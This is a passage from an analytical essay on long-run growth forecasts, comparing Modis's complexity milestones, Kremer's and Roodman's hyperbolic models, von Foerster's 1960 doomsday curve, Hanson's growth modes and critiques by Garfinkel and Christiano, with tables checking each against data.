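where x is the number of the milestone and not the year, M is the final ceiling, α sets the steepness and x₀ is the midpoint. The slope rises almost exponentially at first, peaks at x₀ and then falls as it rose. The best fit put the peak around 1990.

The S-curve fitted somewhat better than the exponential, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%, but 30% is not low enough to reject the exponential. Modis also had a theoretical reason to prefer the S-curve, which was that too many connections make a system less able to adapt, so complexity should have a ceiling. He also thought the exponential was absurd because it put every remaining milestone before 2026. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis notes that the two curves describe the data about equally well except at the most recent point. The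 evidence for a peak was therefore very weak.

A reviewer pointed Modis to a similar list of 13 events by Richard Coren, and an S-curve fitted to that list peaked around 1860. Modis called this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, though he attributed it partly to luck. The gap of about 130 years is small on a scale of 15 billion years, but a peak in 1860 would mean that change began to slow before the telephone was invented.

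The dates below start from the internet milestone, which Modis puts in 1995. The dates for the hyperbola come from applying Korotayev's equation one gap at a time.

| Curve | Dates of the next milestones |
|---|---|
| S-curve, Modis | 2033, 2078, 2146 |
| Exponential, Modis | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
| Hyperbola, Korotayev | 2012, 2020, 2024, 2026 |

Modis's 2024 paper, which grew out of a 2021 talk, reports that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential had appeared. His update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* had suggested that the milestone the S-curve predicted for 2033 might be a cluster that included AI. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts AI as a milestone of 2023, comparable to the internet. By his count, one milestone has arrived since 1995, ten years earlier than the S-curve predicted. The exponential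 predicted five by now and the hyperbola about four, so the S-curve has done best. But Modis both made the forecasts and judged them, and someone who counted smartphones or gene editing would score the curves differently.

The 2025 paper also fits a new curve to 14 milestones in human history, beginning with the domestication of fire. Modis kept three of the old lists, added 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and he checked, and wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, two of whom he credits with suggestions. The next milestone is now forecast for around 2050 to 2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, repeats the forecast and suggests that the milestone might combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

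In both papers he places the peak of complexity at about the present, but the decline after it is a forecast. The last four gaps between milestones on the new list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the gaps are still getting shorter. Nobody can calculate how much complexity AI added until the next milestone arrives. If it comes in 2052, AI will be at the top of his curve, as he expects. If it comes in 2033, the value for AI will be nearly three times the value the curve predicts, and there will be no sign of a peak.

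Modis has raised the objection about memory himself. In a book chapter, he asked whether the crowding of milestones might be "simply a matter of perception", after someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list. He doubted that anyone would know what Facebook was in a thousand years, though social media is now part of his fourteenth milestone. In 2025 he answered that people don't forget the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for much forgetting. It is plausible that people wouldn't forget writing or the steam engine. But if the forecasts depend mostly on recent milestones, the nearly 700,000 years between fire and printing hardly affect them.

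### Independent lists and measured quantities

The best reply to the objection is that the acceleration also appears where one person's memory can't explain it. Korotayev had serious doubts about both Modis's and Panov's lists until he compared them. Modis and Panov had worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources, and most of Panov's sources were Russian. They chose largely different events for the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, yet the curves fitted to their lists were almost identical, with end dates two years apart.

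The agreement between the two lists is weaker evidence than it looks. The one-over-age rule produces the same curve whoever makes the list, and two people making lists around 2000 would get similar end dates. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the lists had also agreed on the events. Both lists also follow the human line of descent, through apes and early humans to *Homo sapiens*. A list of any living species' splits from ever closer relatives would crowd toward the present too.

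Major events need not come faster over time, however. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that the universe's development slowed for a few billion years after the Big Bang, whereas development on Earth has sped up.

Measured quantities are better evidence, because nobody has to decide which events were important. Karnofsky cites a calculation that assumes energy use grows by 2.3% a year, which is slower than the American average since the 1600s. Energy use can't have grown that fast for long before then, because a thousand years of such growth would multiply it by more than seven billion, far more than it has actually grown since the Middle Ages. Its growth must therefore have sped up at some point. Estimates of world population and output also show faster growth in recent centuries than in ancient times.

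These measurements are evidence that change accelerated over the human part of the record, but not that it has been accelerating since life began. They also don't show when the acceleration will end. Energy use growing at a steady 2.3% a year increases about tenfold every century, and no year on that curve stands out from the rest.

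## The view that economic growth speeds up as the economy grows

One explanation for the faster growth of recent centuries is that a larger economy supports more people, more people have more ideas, and more ideas make the economy grow faster. If this is right, growth normally accelerates over history, and the fairly steady growth of recent decades needs a separate explanation.

### How people, ideas and output feed one another

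The first part of the argument, which the economist Simon Kuznets put forward in 1960, is that a larger population contains more geniuses, and everyone can benefit from what each of them discovers. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but any number can copy its design, so a single discovery can raise output all over the world.

The second part is older and comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, when people produced more food, more of their children survived, and the population grew until income per person fell back to about what it took to stay alive. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer combined the two parts in one model and tested it on population estimates going back a million years.

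A simplified version of Kremer's model starts with output, Y, which depends on the level of technology, A, and the number of people, P, who work a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·P^α

The exponent α is less than 1 because crowding more people onto the same land makes each of them less productive. If income per person always returns to a subsistence level m, then Y = m·P, and the population that the world can support is

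P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

With α at two-thirds, for example, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. Now suppose that everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, and that each idea improves technology by the same percentage. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to population, c·P. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of P = s·P, where s = c/(1−α)

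Output is proportional to population in this model, so it follows the same equation with a different s. Doubling the population doubles the growth rate.

Ideas probably don't come that easily. People duplicate one another's inventions, and discoveries get harder once the easy ones are gone. Both effects weaken the feedback, which gives a more general equation:

growth rate of y = s·y^B

Here y can stand for population or output. When B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. When B is 0.5, the economy has to quadruple for its growth rate to double. When B is 0, growth is exponential, and when B is negative, growth slows as the economy gets larger. Kremer's estimate of B, which Roodman cites, was 1.22. It came from population data that ended in 1960, just before birth rates began to fall around the world.

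The same feedback can work through investment. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language companion to his technical paper, Roodman (2020) imagines an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Investment doubles all four over a generation. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output is 6 × 6 = 36. Output has grown fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology had stayed at 1, output would only have doubled each generation, so the acceleration depends on technology growing too.

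### Why any B above zero leads to infinity

A growth rate is the yearly change in y divided by y, so the general equation is the superexponential one again, dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). The easiest way to find when it reaches infinity is to follow x = y^(−B), which shrinks as the economy grows. Its rate of change is

dx/dt = −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt = −B·s

So x falls by the same amount every year. It starts above zero and must reach zero eventually, and when x is zero, y is infinite. If the economy is now growing at a rate g, the time left works out at

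years left = 1/(B·g)

An economy growing at 3% a year would reach infinity in about 61 years if B is 0.55, in about 333 years if B is 0.1, and never if B is 0. The economist Robert Solow, whose own growth model leads to steady growth, joked that exceeding any bound eventually is very different from doing so "before Christmas".

### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve of this kind to world population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people differ because they can communicate, which lets them form ever larger coalitions until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. They thought that more people make the coalition stronger.

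They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The curve that fitted best was

population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

and its typical error was about 7%. It reached infinity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. That is 13 November 2026, which was a Friday and also von Foerster's birthday. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his own day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The exact day was a joke, but they were serious about limiting families to slightly more than two children. Our great-great-grandchildren would not starve, they warned, but would be "squeezed to death".

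The day has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. The table gives the curve's value at the start of each year.

| Year | Population on the 1960 curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 6.9 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

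In 1990, thirty years after the forecast, world population was slightly above the predicted level. By 2020, the prediction was more than three times the actual population. The error was visible much earlier in the growth rate, which peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. For the forecast to hold, the rate had to reach 2.7% by 1990 and 14% by 2020.

Under Malthusian conditions, more output leads to more children, and this is the step where the feedback failed. Income per person more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2019, but the average number of children per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s.

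In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025), a physicist at the University of Maryland, plotted 1 divided by population, using data up to 2023. If population follows a simple hyperbolic curve, this quantity falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date when population would become infinite. The data from 1700 to 2000 closely follow such a line, which would reach zero in 2030.

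Before 1700 the data follow a different curve. Until about 3000 BCE, population tripled roughly every three thousand years. It then grew a little faster than exponentially, on a course that would have reached infinity in 3130 CE. Around 1693 the line became four times as steep, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. If he is right, a single hyperbola does not fit the last two thousand years of population growth, and the strength of the feedback can change abruptly.

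After 2000 the data bend away from the line. Near the bend, Yakovenko's formula comes to

population = 263 billion / √((2030 − year)² + 32²)

which peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations' 2024 projection puts the peak in the mid-2080s. The evidence so far favours the UN. World population was 8.06 billion in 2023, and at about 70 million more people a year it would have passed Yakovenko's maximum by early 2026. The steep fall after 2030 also comes from the symmetry of the formula, since there are no data yet on a shrinking world population. Yakovenko allows that the peak might come a decade or two later, and calls such a delay "minuscule on the scale of human history".

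### A model of the world economy since 10,000 BCE

Output kept rising after birth rates fell, because people became richer. Roodman therefore studied gross world product (GWP), which he considers a better measure of the capacity to innovate than population. His paper dates from June 2020 and uses data through 2019, but he didn't post it to arXiv until May 2026.

He calculated GWP by multiplying population by income per person. For 10,000 BCE, he multiplied 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year in 1990 dollars, which gives $1.6 billion. By 2019 GWP had reached $73.6 trillion. Estimates of income are scarce before 1500, so he filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. The ancient figures are very rough, and he gave the oldest about a third of the weight of the newest. The growth rates below come from his series.

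| Period | GWP at the start, in 1990 dollars | Average growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BCE | 1.6 billion | 0.02% | 3,700 years |
| 3000 BCE–1 CE | 5.9 billion | 0.09% | 800 years |
| 1–1000 | 78 billion | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 120 billion | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500–1820 | 274 billion | 0.31% | 220 years |
| 1820–1950 | 741 billion | 1.5% | 46 years |
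| 1950–2019 | 5.3 trillion | 3.9% | 18 years |

Growth sped up overall but not steadily, and in the first millennium it slowed for centuries. Roodman's model makes room for such setbacks by adding chance to the feedback equation:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The term with s and B is the feedback. The δ term is slightly negative and stands for the decay of knowledge and equipment. In the last term, dW is a random shock at each instant and σ sets how large the shocks are. Shocks have lasting effects because growth depends on the size of the economy. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, while an early invention speeds up growth from then on.

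Roodman fitted the model to GWP since 10,000 BCE and got a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that B, an economy's growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes about 3.5 times as large. He also tested exponential growth at a single rate for all 12,000 years and decisively rejected it, though hardly anyone defends that view.

Roodman then used the fitted model to simulate alternative histories, all starting from the actual GWP of 10,000 BCE. In his first twenty runs, output became infinite by 3000 BCE in one and had not done so by 5000 CE in others. Actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of a larger set of simulations. When he started from the GWP of 2019 instead, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a margin of 16 years either way. The probability that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10^69, although he had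 hoped that adding randomness to the model would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

That tiny probability assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct. The date is less certain than its margin suggests, because it also depends on which data go into the model.

| Data | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, one figure a decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
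| GWP from 10,000 BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, one figure a decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population alone from 10,000 BCE, one figure a decade after 1950 | 0.56 | 2175 |

Roodman prefers one figure a decade because yearly figures include short booms and slumps, which he thinks hide some of the long-run feedback. He mildly prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because figures for earlier dates are even more speculative, and because language, which emerged perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread. Both choices are reasonable, but using yearly figures instead would move his date by 26 years. Errors in the ancient figures seem to matter less. When he raised or lowered all the estimates, changing the oldest by a factor of almost three and recent ones hardly at all,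 the date stayed between 2043 and 2050.

Starting the model a million years ago changes its account of the past. With yearly figures after 1950, the estimated chance that humanity would never take off is 98%, and only one of 99 simulated histories takes off. When Roodman starts the model in 10,000 BCE with his preferred data, a takeoff at some point is almost certain. He suggests that either our ancestors were very lucky or the model leaves out something important. He thinks it surely does leave things out.

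### Where the model fails

The model's errors come in runs of high or low values, whereas they would look random if the model were right. When Roodman fitted the model to data that stopped in 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, real GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even after he had added the intervening data, so growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicted. All the values since 1990 were low, which means recent growth has been slower than predicted.

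The table below uses his preferred values of s and B, leaves out random shocks, and starts each period from actual GWP.

| Period | Yearly growth from the fitted equation | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.9% | 3.1% |
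| 1990–2000 | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 7.4% | 3.6% |

Since 1960, GWP has ranked lower and lower in the range the model predicts. The postwar boom was so strong that growth stayed above the equation's rate until about 1980. Growth has been below that rate since then, and by the 2010s it was less than half the equation's rate. GWP grew more than fivefold between 1970 and 2019. With a B of 0.55, that should have made growth about two and a half times as fast, but growth was slower in the 2010s than in the 1960s.

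The shortfall matters a great deal for the date. With 2019's GWP in billions of dollars, the equation gives

growth rate = 0.000147 × 73,640^0.552 ≈ 7.1%

whereas the real economy grew by 2.9% that year. The equation calculates growth from the size of the economy alone, so it takes no account of how fast the economy has been growing lately. In effect, the forecast of 2047 assumes that the world has already completed an acceleration from about 3% to 7%, which would be the slowest part of the climb.

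A rough correction is to keep B at 0.55 and put the actual growth rate into the formula for the years left until infinity. At 7.1%, infinity is 25 years from 2019, in about 2045, close to Roodman's median. At 3.6%, the average for the 2010s, it is 51 years away, in about 2070. At 2.9%, it is 62 years away, in about 2082. Explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, would begin about six years before infinity in each case, so the correction moves its start from around 2039 to between 2064 and 2076.

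World economic growth has shown no sign of catching up with the fitted equation since 2019. The pandemic shrank the world economy in 2020, and a rebound followed. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put growth in 2024 at 3.3% in its *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025). The IMF's latest forecast for 2026 is 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If the world had followed the equation from 2019, growth would have been about 9% in 2024 and nearly 10% in 2026.

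As long as growth stays near 3%, the corrected formula will keep predicting infinite output about 60 years ahead. The original model's date has already moved later in a similar way. Roodman's median year was 2031 using data up to 2000, and adding 19 more years of data moved it to 2047. Even the corrected dates assume that the feedback will resume immediately at its old strength, which the last half-century gives little reason to expect.

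Roodman replies that growth has slowed before and then picked up again. His series supports this, since the slow first millennium came before the fastest growth in history. He also points out that economists have no simple theory of why growth in the richest countries should be steady. Standard models produce steady growth because they assume that technology or population grows at a constant rate. When he let output affect every input, steady growth almost never occurred. The recent slowdown could therefore be a pause, but we cannot tell from the data whether it is, or how long a pause would last.

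### A sign of instability

Roodman does not expect output to become infinite in 2047 or at any other time. He treats infinity as a sign that the equation has been applied outside the conditions in which it works, and he looks for what it leaves out. New ideas take time to spread, whereas in the equation each one raises output everywhere at once. This delay rules out infinite output but still allows enormous output. People would also change what they buy, save and invest as their circumstances changed. And the economy depends on natural resources and a limited flow of energy from the sun and the Earth's interior.

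He tested the last of these by adding natural resources to a simulated economy, which used them up as it grew. Output began to explode as before, but then resources ran out and output collapsed to almost nothing. Two other simulations differed only in whether technology, capital and skills started at 0.03117 or 0.03107, with population at 1. The first economy eventually exploded, while the second sank into permanent poverty.

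Roodman's main conclusion from these results is that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. He thinks that GWP "might someday spike or plunge or follow a complicated path in between". He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion if the long-run pattern continues, but he also lists an AI disaster among the possible causes of a collapse.

The claim that growth speeds up as the economy grows is better supported than any of the dates, but much less useful for forecasting AI. The model's only variable is the size of the economy, so it leaves out AI, computing power and research. Its forecast assumes that more output still speeds up growth as strongly as it did in the past. For most of the period the model covers, more output sped up growth largely because it led to more people, which it no longer does. AI might restore this feedback by doing the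 work of additional people, but the model would then describe growth after such AI exists, and we can't use it to predict when that will be.

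## The view that growth has risen in a few separate jumps

A smooth feedback curve predicts growth that is too slow for the nineteenth century and too fast for the years since 1990. The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by jumps in the growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted such a model to estimates of world output going back two million years. He found three growth modes, for foraging, farming and industry, and added the growth of animal brains as a comparison from before any economy existed. The doubling times below are rounded.

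| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings, by Hanson's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 35 million years | | 16 |
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 140-fold | 9 |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250-fold | 7.5 |
| Industry | 15 years | 67-fold | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson calculates the foraging doubling time from a population of about 10,000 two million years ago and about 4 million when farming began. That is a 400-fold increase, or 8.6 doublings, so each doubling took about 230,000 years on average.

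Hanson sees regularities in this short list. Each mode grew roughly 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Foraging lasted two million years and farming about ten thousand, but the economy doubled a similar number of times in each. Each transition took less time than the old economy needed to double. The move to farming took a few thousand years, and the move to industry took a few centuries. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson notes that fire, writing and computers are missing from the list because none of them changed the basic growth rate.

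### How a new mode takes over

Hanson suggests that a new mode can start only once the economy is large or dense enough. Farming may have needed enough foragers, and industry enough farmers. The new mode then starts as a tiny sector within the old economy and grows at its own fast rate.

Suppose a farming economy doubles every 1,000 years and contains an industrial sector that doubles every 15 years. When industry makes up 1% of output, it raises overall growth from 0.07% a year to about 0.12%, which nobody alive would notice. About a century later, industry makes up half of output and growth is 2.4%. If the new sector instead doubled every 22 days, it would add about one percentage point to annual growth when it was 0.1% of the economy, and it would be half of the economy only seven months later.

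This example simply adds the two sectors together. Hanson's preferred model lets them help or displace each other:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a sets how abruptly the new one takes over. When a is 1, the two modes add up. A higher value makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. His best-fit value of a was 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for the switch to industry, which made farming more productive and employed the workers this freed.

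Even a transition as gradual as the industrial one would feel sudden today. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), Hanson worked through an example in which the world economy grows by 6% in 2040, 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046. He thinks the most likely cause is machines that can do nearly all human work, because most of the world's income pays for labour and the supply of people grows slowly. Hal Finney, who reposted the essay to a mailing list, asked how this fitted with Hanson's argument in another paper that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broad as the computer.

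### Extrapolating to the next jump

If the next jump is as large as an earlier one, we can estimate the new doubling time by dividing industry's doubling time, taken here as 15 years, by the size of that earlier jump. A 250-fold jump, like the one to farming, would give a doubling time of 22 days, and a 67-fold jump, like the one to industry, would give 82 days. Both results depend on the 15-year figure.

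| Doubling time of industry | Next doubling time, after a 250-fold jump | Next doubling time, if the jump to industry repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years, Hanson's best fit | 9 days | 15 days (159-fold) |
| 15 years, his usual figure | 22 days | 82 days (67-fold) |
| 23 years, at 3% growth | 34 days | 201 days (43-fold) |

In 2008 Hanson forecast that after the next jump the economy would double every week to every month. His estimated speedup of 60- to 250-fold gives roughly that range if the economy doubles every six years before the jump, but three weeks to three months if it doubles every 15 years. The six-year figure comes from his preferred model, in which the move to industry is still under way and growth is heading for about 12% a year. The world economy has never grown that fast, and it now grows at about 3%.

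To estimate when the next growth mode will begin, we have to assume that modes last for similar numbers of doublings. In Roodman's GWP series, output doubled 8.9 times under farming, from 10,000 BCE to 1820, and 6.6 times under industry by 2019. If industry also lasts for 8.9 doublings, it had 2.2 left in 2019. At 3% growth, each doubling takes 23.4 years, so the next mode would begin in about 2071.

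That date moves a long way if we draw the boundaries differently.

| Industry lasts as long as | Doublings allowed | Industry's doublings by 2019 | Next mode due, at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, from 10,000 BCE to 1500 | 7.4 | 8.1 | already overdue, since about 2006 |
| Farming, from 3000 BCE to 1820 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 2027 |
| Farming, from 10,000 BCE to 1820 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 2071 |
| Animal brains | 16 | 6.6 | 2239 |

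Each of these choices is defensible. World output was already growing faster after 1500 than before, and in Hanson's model farming overtakes foraging around 4900 BCE, between the two starting dates in the table. His paper shows the same spread. With one way of counting doublings, his preferred model put the next transition in 1976, 1996 or 2072, and the first two dates had already passed when he published them. Another way of counting gave 2067, 2075 or 2120.

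Two completed economic modes are too few to show how much the length of a mode varies. Even if every mode's length is drawn at random from the same distribution, the third has a one-in-three chance of lasting longer than both of the first two, and the record gives no indication of how much longer.

The sizes of the jumps are just as sensitive to assumptions. Hanson also fitted a simpler model that adds up four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. It splits the rise of industry into two steps, so the speed-ups are about 270-fold, 15-fold and 4-fold, and they no longer follow a regular pattern. Its average error was 1.8%, against 1.7% for the model he prefers, so the two fit the data almost equally well. The sizes also depend on when foraging began. If the 10,000 people lived 300,000 years ago, at the beginning of *Homo sapiens*, the population doubled about every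 34,000 years and farming was only a 34-fold jump.

Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900. The four-exponential version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted 22-fold, mainly because its projected date for industry taking over was about 2060 instead of 2020. The first result is impressive, but industry was already well established in 1900, and nobody has tested whether the method can predict when a new mode will begin.

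### How Hanson's forecast changed

In a June 1998 mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson suggested that a faster mode might arrive within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The same month he published *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, which analyzes growth in terms of investment supply and demand. He wrote there that, based on historical trends, the change was roughly 150 years away.

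In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (March 2000), Hanson expected a new growth mode within the next century, with a doubling time of weeks. In under two years, the latest date he expected for the new mode had moved from about 2048 to about 2100, while the growth he predicted had become much faster. The world economy had not changed enough to explain this. The wide range he gave in 1998 is close to what the four-exponential model yields, and the narrow range comes from the model he later preferred. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

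Hanson now expects a longer wait. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an interview from when GPT-3 was still in the news, he gave about 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and was fairly sure it would not come within thirty years. He based this on the very small share of the world's income that goes to AI, and on having seen impressive demonstrations come and go since the 1980s. He still expected the economy to double every few months once such AI was cheap. He argued that a factory can already produce goods worth its own cost in a few months, but can't produce the people who work in it.

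Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a society of computer copies of human brains. In an Info-Tech Research Group podcast ten years after it came out, he said that in the last few years he had come to fear, and perhaps expect, that this future would be "put off for longer" than he had hoped.

### The record before 1800

Both the smooth curve and the jumps depend on figures for ancient output, and so mostly on estimates of ancient population. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel writes that, as far as he could tell, the population figures Kremer used for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE derive from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Hanson used the same estimates for the farming era, and had two population figures for the whole foraging era before 10,000 BCE.

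Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He estimated B, a measure of how strongly growth depended on population size, where zero means steady growth. For the period from 10,000 BCE to 1700, his estimate lay between about −0.2 and 0.5. It rose clearly above zero only when he included data from about 1750 onward, and a single jump can also have that effect. He pointed out that an imaginary history with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would also give a B above zero.

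Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B equals one, roughly the value Kremer had found, when the important question is whether B is above zero. This is a fair correction. Garfinkel's range is consistent with quite strong feedback before 1700, but also with none. Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, but he knew of no simple theory that would explain them.

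The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on Garfinkel's post, defended continuous acceleration as the simpler model. Hanson's model of three exponentials has eight adjustable numbers to Roodman's four, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Christiano also thought that three plain exponentials fit the data since 1500, the most reliable part of the record, very badly. Hanson's model fits those centuries only by making the switch to industry so gradual that it looks much like continuous acceleration. When Christiano simulated smooth growth with random shocks, the results often looked like two separate growth rates spliced together, so the known revolutions could be runs of favorable shocks.

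He nevertheless accepted Garfinkel's main complaint about the data, which matters because one wrong estimate could reverse the trend in Roodman's figures. Those figures imply average growth of 0.039% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and 0.084% from then until 1500, so the growth rate roughly doubled. If output in 1 CE was twice the estimate, the rates become 0.046% and 0.038%, which means growth slowed. Christiano thought an error of that size entirely plausible. Roodman's check on his forecast would not have detected it, because he raised or lowered all the old figures together.

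Archaeologists also estimate population by counting the radiocarbon dates from each period, since more people leave more remains. In the regional studies that Garfinkel read, these counts often show a burst of growth around the start of intensive farming and then flat or even falling numbers. That looks more like a jump than a steady acceleration. But the bursts come at different times in different places, and people who change how they live may also change how much they leave behind. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that the counts are useless for settling the question.

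Before farming, populations rose and fell with the climate. Simulations put Europe's population at about 330,000 people 30,000 years ago, 130,000 near the coldest part of the ice age 23,000 years ago, and 410,000 by 13,000 years ago. Radiocarbon counts show a similar collapse and recovery. In Australia, the population fell by about 60% during the same cold period. In South America, it fluctuated around a constant level from 9,000 to 5,500 years ago.

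At Hanson's foraging rate, a population would grow by about 5% in 17,000 years. Over that length of time, Europe's population fell by 60% and then tripled. The doubling time of 250,000 years is therefore only an average between two distant and uncertain dates, and it may not describe how any population grew. If foragers' normal growth rate was zero, farming was a break with the past, but no one can say by what factor growth sped up. Hanson would then have only one jump, from farming to industry, on which to base a forecast of the next jump's size. Christiano acknowledged that zero growth would also be a problem for the smooth curve, which requires slow but positive growth before farming.

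### What a jump can tell us about dates

In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky thought that most of his argument would survive if history turned out to consist of separate growth modes. Nobody disputes that the industrial period has been far shorter than the ones before it and has grown far faster, and if growth has jumped before, it could jump again. Both smooth acceleration and separate jumps contradict the claim that a large change this century would break with a long history of steady growth. He granted that jumps make his case somewhat weaker, and that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

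He is right that a large change remains plausible, but its date is harder to predict if growth comes in jumps. With a smooth curve, we can estimate the date from the economy's present size and growth rate, and test the curve against each new decade of data. That is how we know that growth has fallen behind Roodman's equation. If growth comes in jumps, it stays steady until shortly before the next one, so an economy growing at 3% a year would look the same in 2026 whether the jump were due in 2040 or 2300. Half a century without acceleration is therefore not evidence against a jump, though it does count against Hanson's preferred model, in which growth was supposed to keep rising toward 12%.

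The remaining clue would be a small part of the economy that already grows at the next mode's pace. Hanson's possible example from the last transition is the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. But many things grow much faster than the economy for a while, and Hanson notes that nearly all of them slow down once the size of the economy starts to limit them.

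## The view that growth will stay steady or slow down

Another view is that steady growth is normal for a rich economy and will either continue or slow down. The best evidence for it comes from the United States, where, as Roodman notes, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. If growth instead accelerates smoothly or comes in jumps, the steady growth of recent decades is a pause.

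At that rate, output per person doubles every 41 years, and over two centuries it has risen about 29-fold. In that time Americans adopted railways, electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet. These all changed daily life, but none permanently raised the growth rate. People who expect AI to follow this pattern think it will keep growth going, as earlier inventions did, rather than multiply the growth rate.

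World population is growing by about 1% a year, and even in the United Nations' high projection, this rate falls to 0.7% by 2100. If poorer countries catch up and output per person then grows at the American rate everywhere, the world economy will grow by about 2.4% a year, or 1.7% if population stops growing. At 1.7% a year, the average person in a rich country in 2100 would produce about 3.5 times as much as today, which is a large change but similar to the one between 1950 and now.

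The recent past is also much better measured than the distant past, since statisticians have yearly accounts for the last several decades. And people in 2050 will probably live more like people in 1990 than like Neolithic farmers, whose numbers depended on how much food their land could grow. Both are good reasons to give recent growth more weight in a forecast for the next few decades. But a record that starts in 1820 begins just after the last great change in growth, so forecasters can't tell from it how often such changes happen.

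### Why the acceleration stopped

The world economy's doubling time stopped shrinking in the 1960s, just as world population growth peaked. The most likely link is the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones as countries grow richer. After that shift, extra output raised incomes instead of adding people who might have ideas.

Roodman follows the economist Oded Galor in explaining why parents chose smaller families. Better technology raised the demand for skilled workers, so parents spent more on educating each child and had fewer of them. Population could not have followed the old curve for much longer anyway, because people can only have so many children. Machines made up for some of the missing workers, but a tractor can only replace a farmhand's labour, not the ideas that the farmhand or their children might have had.

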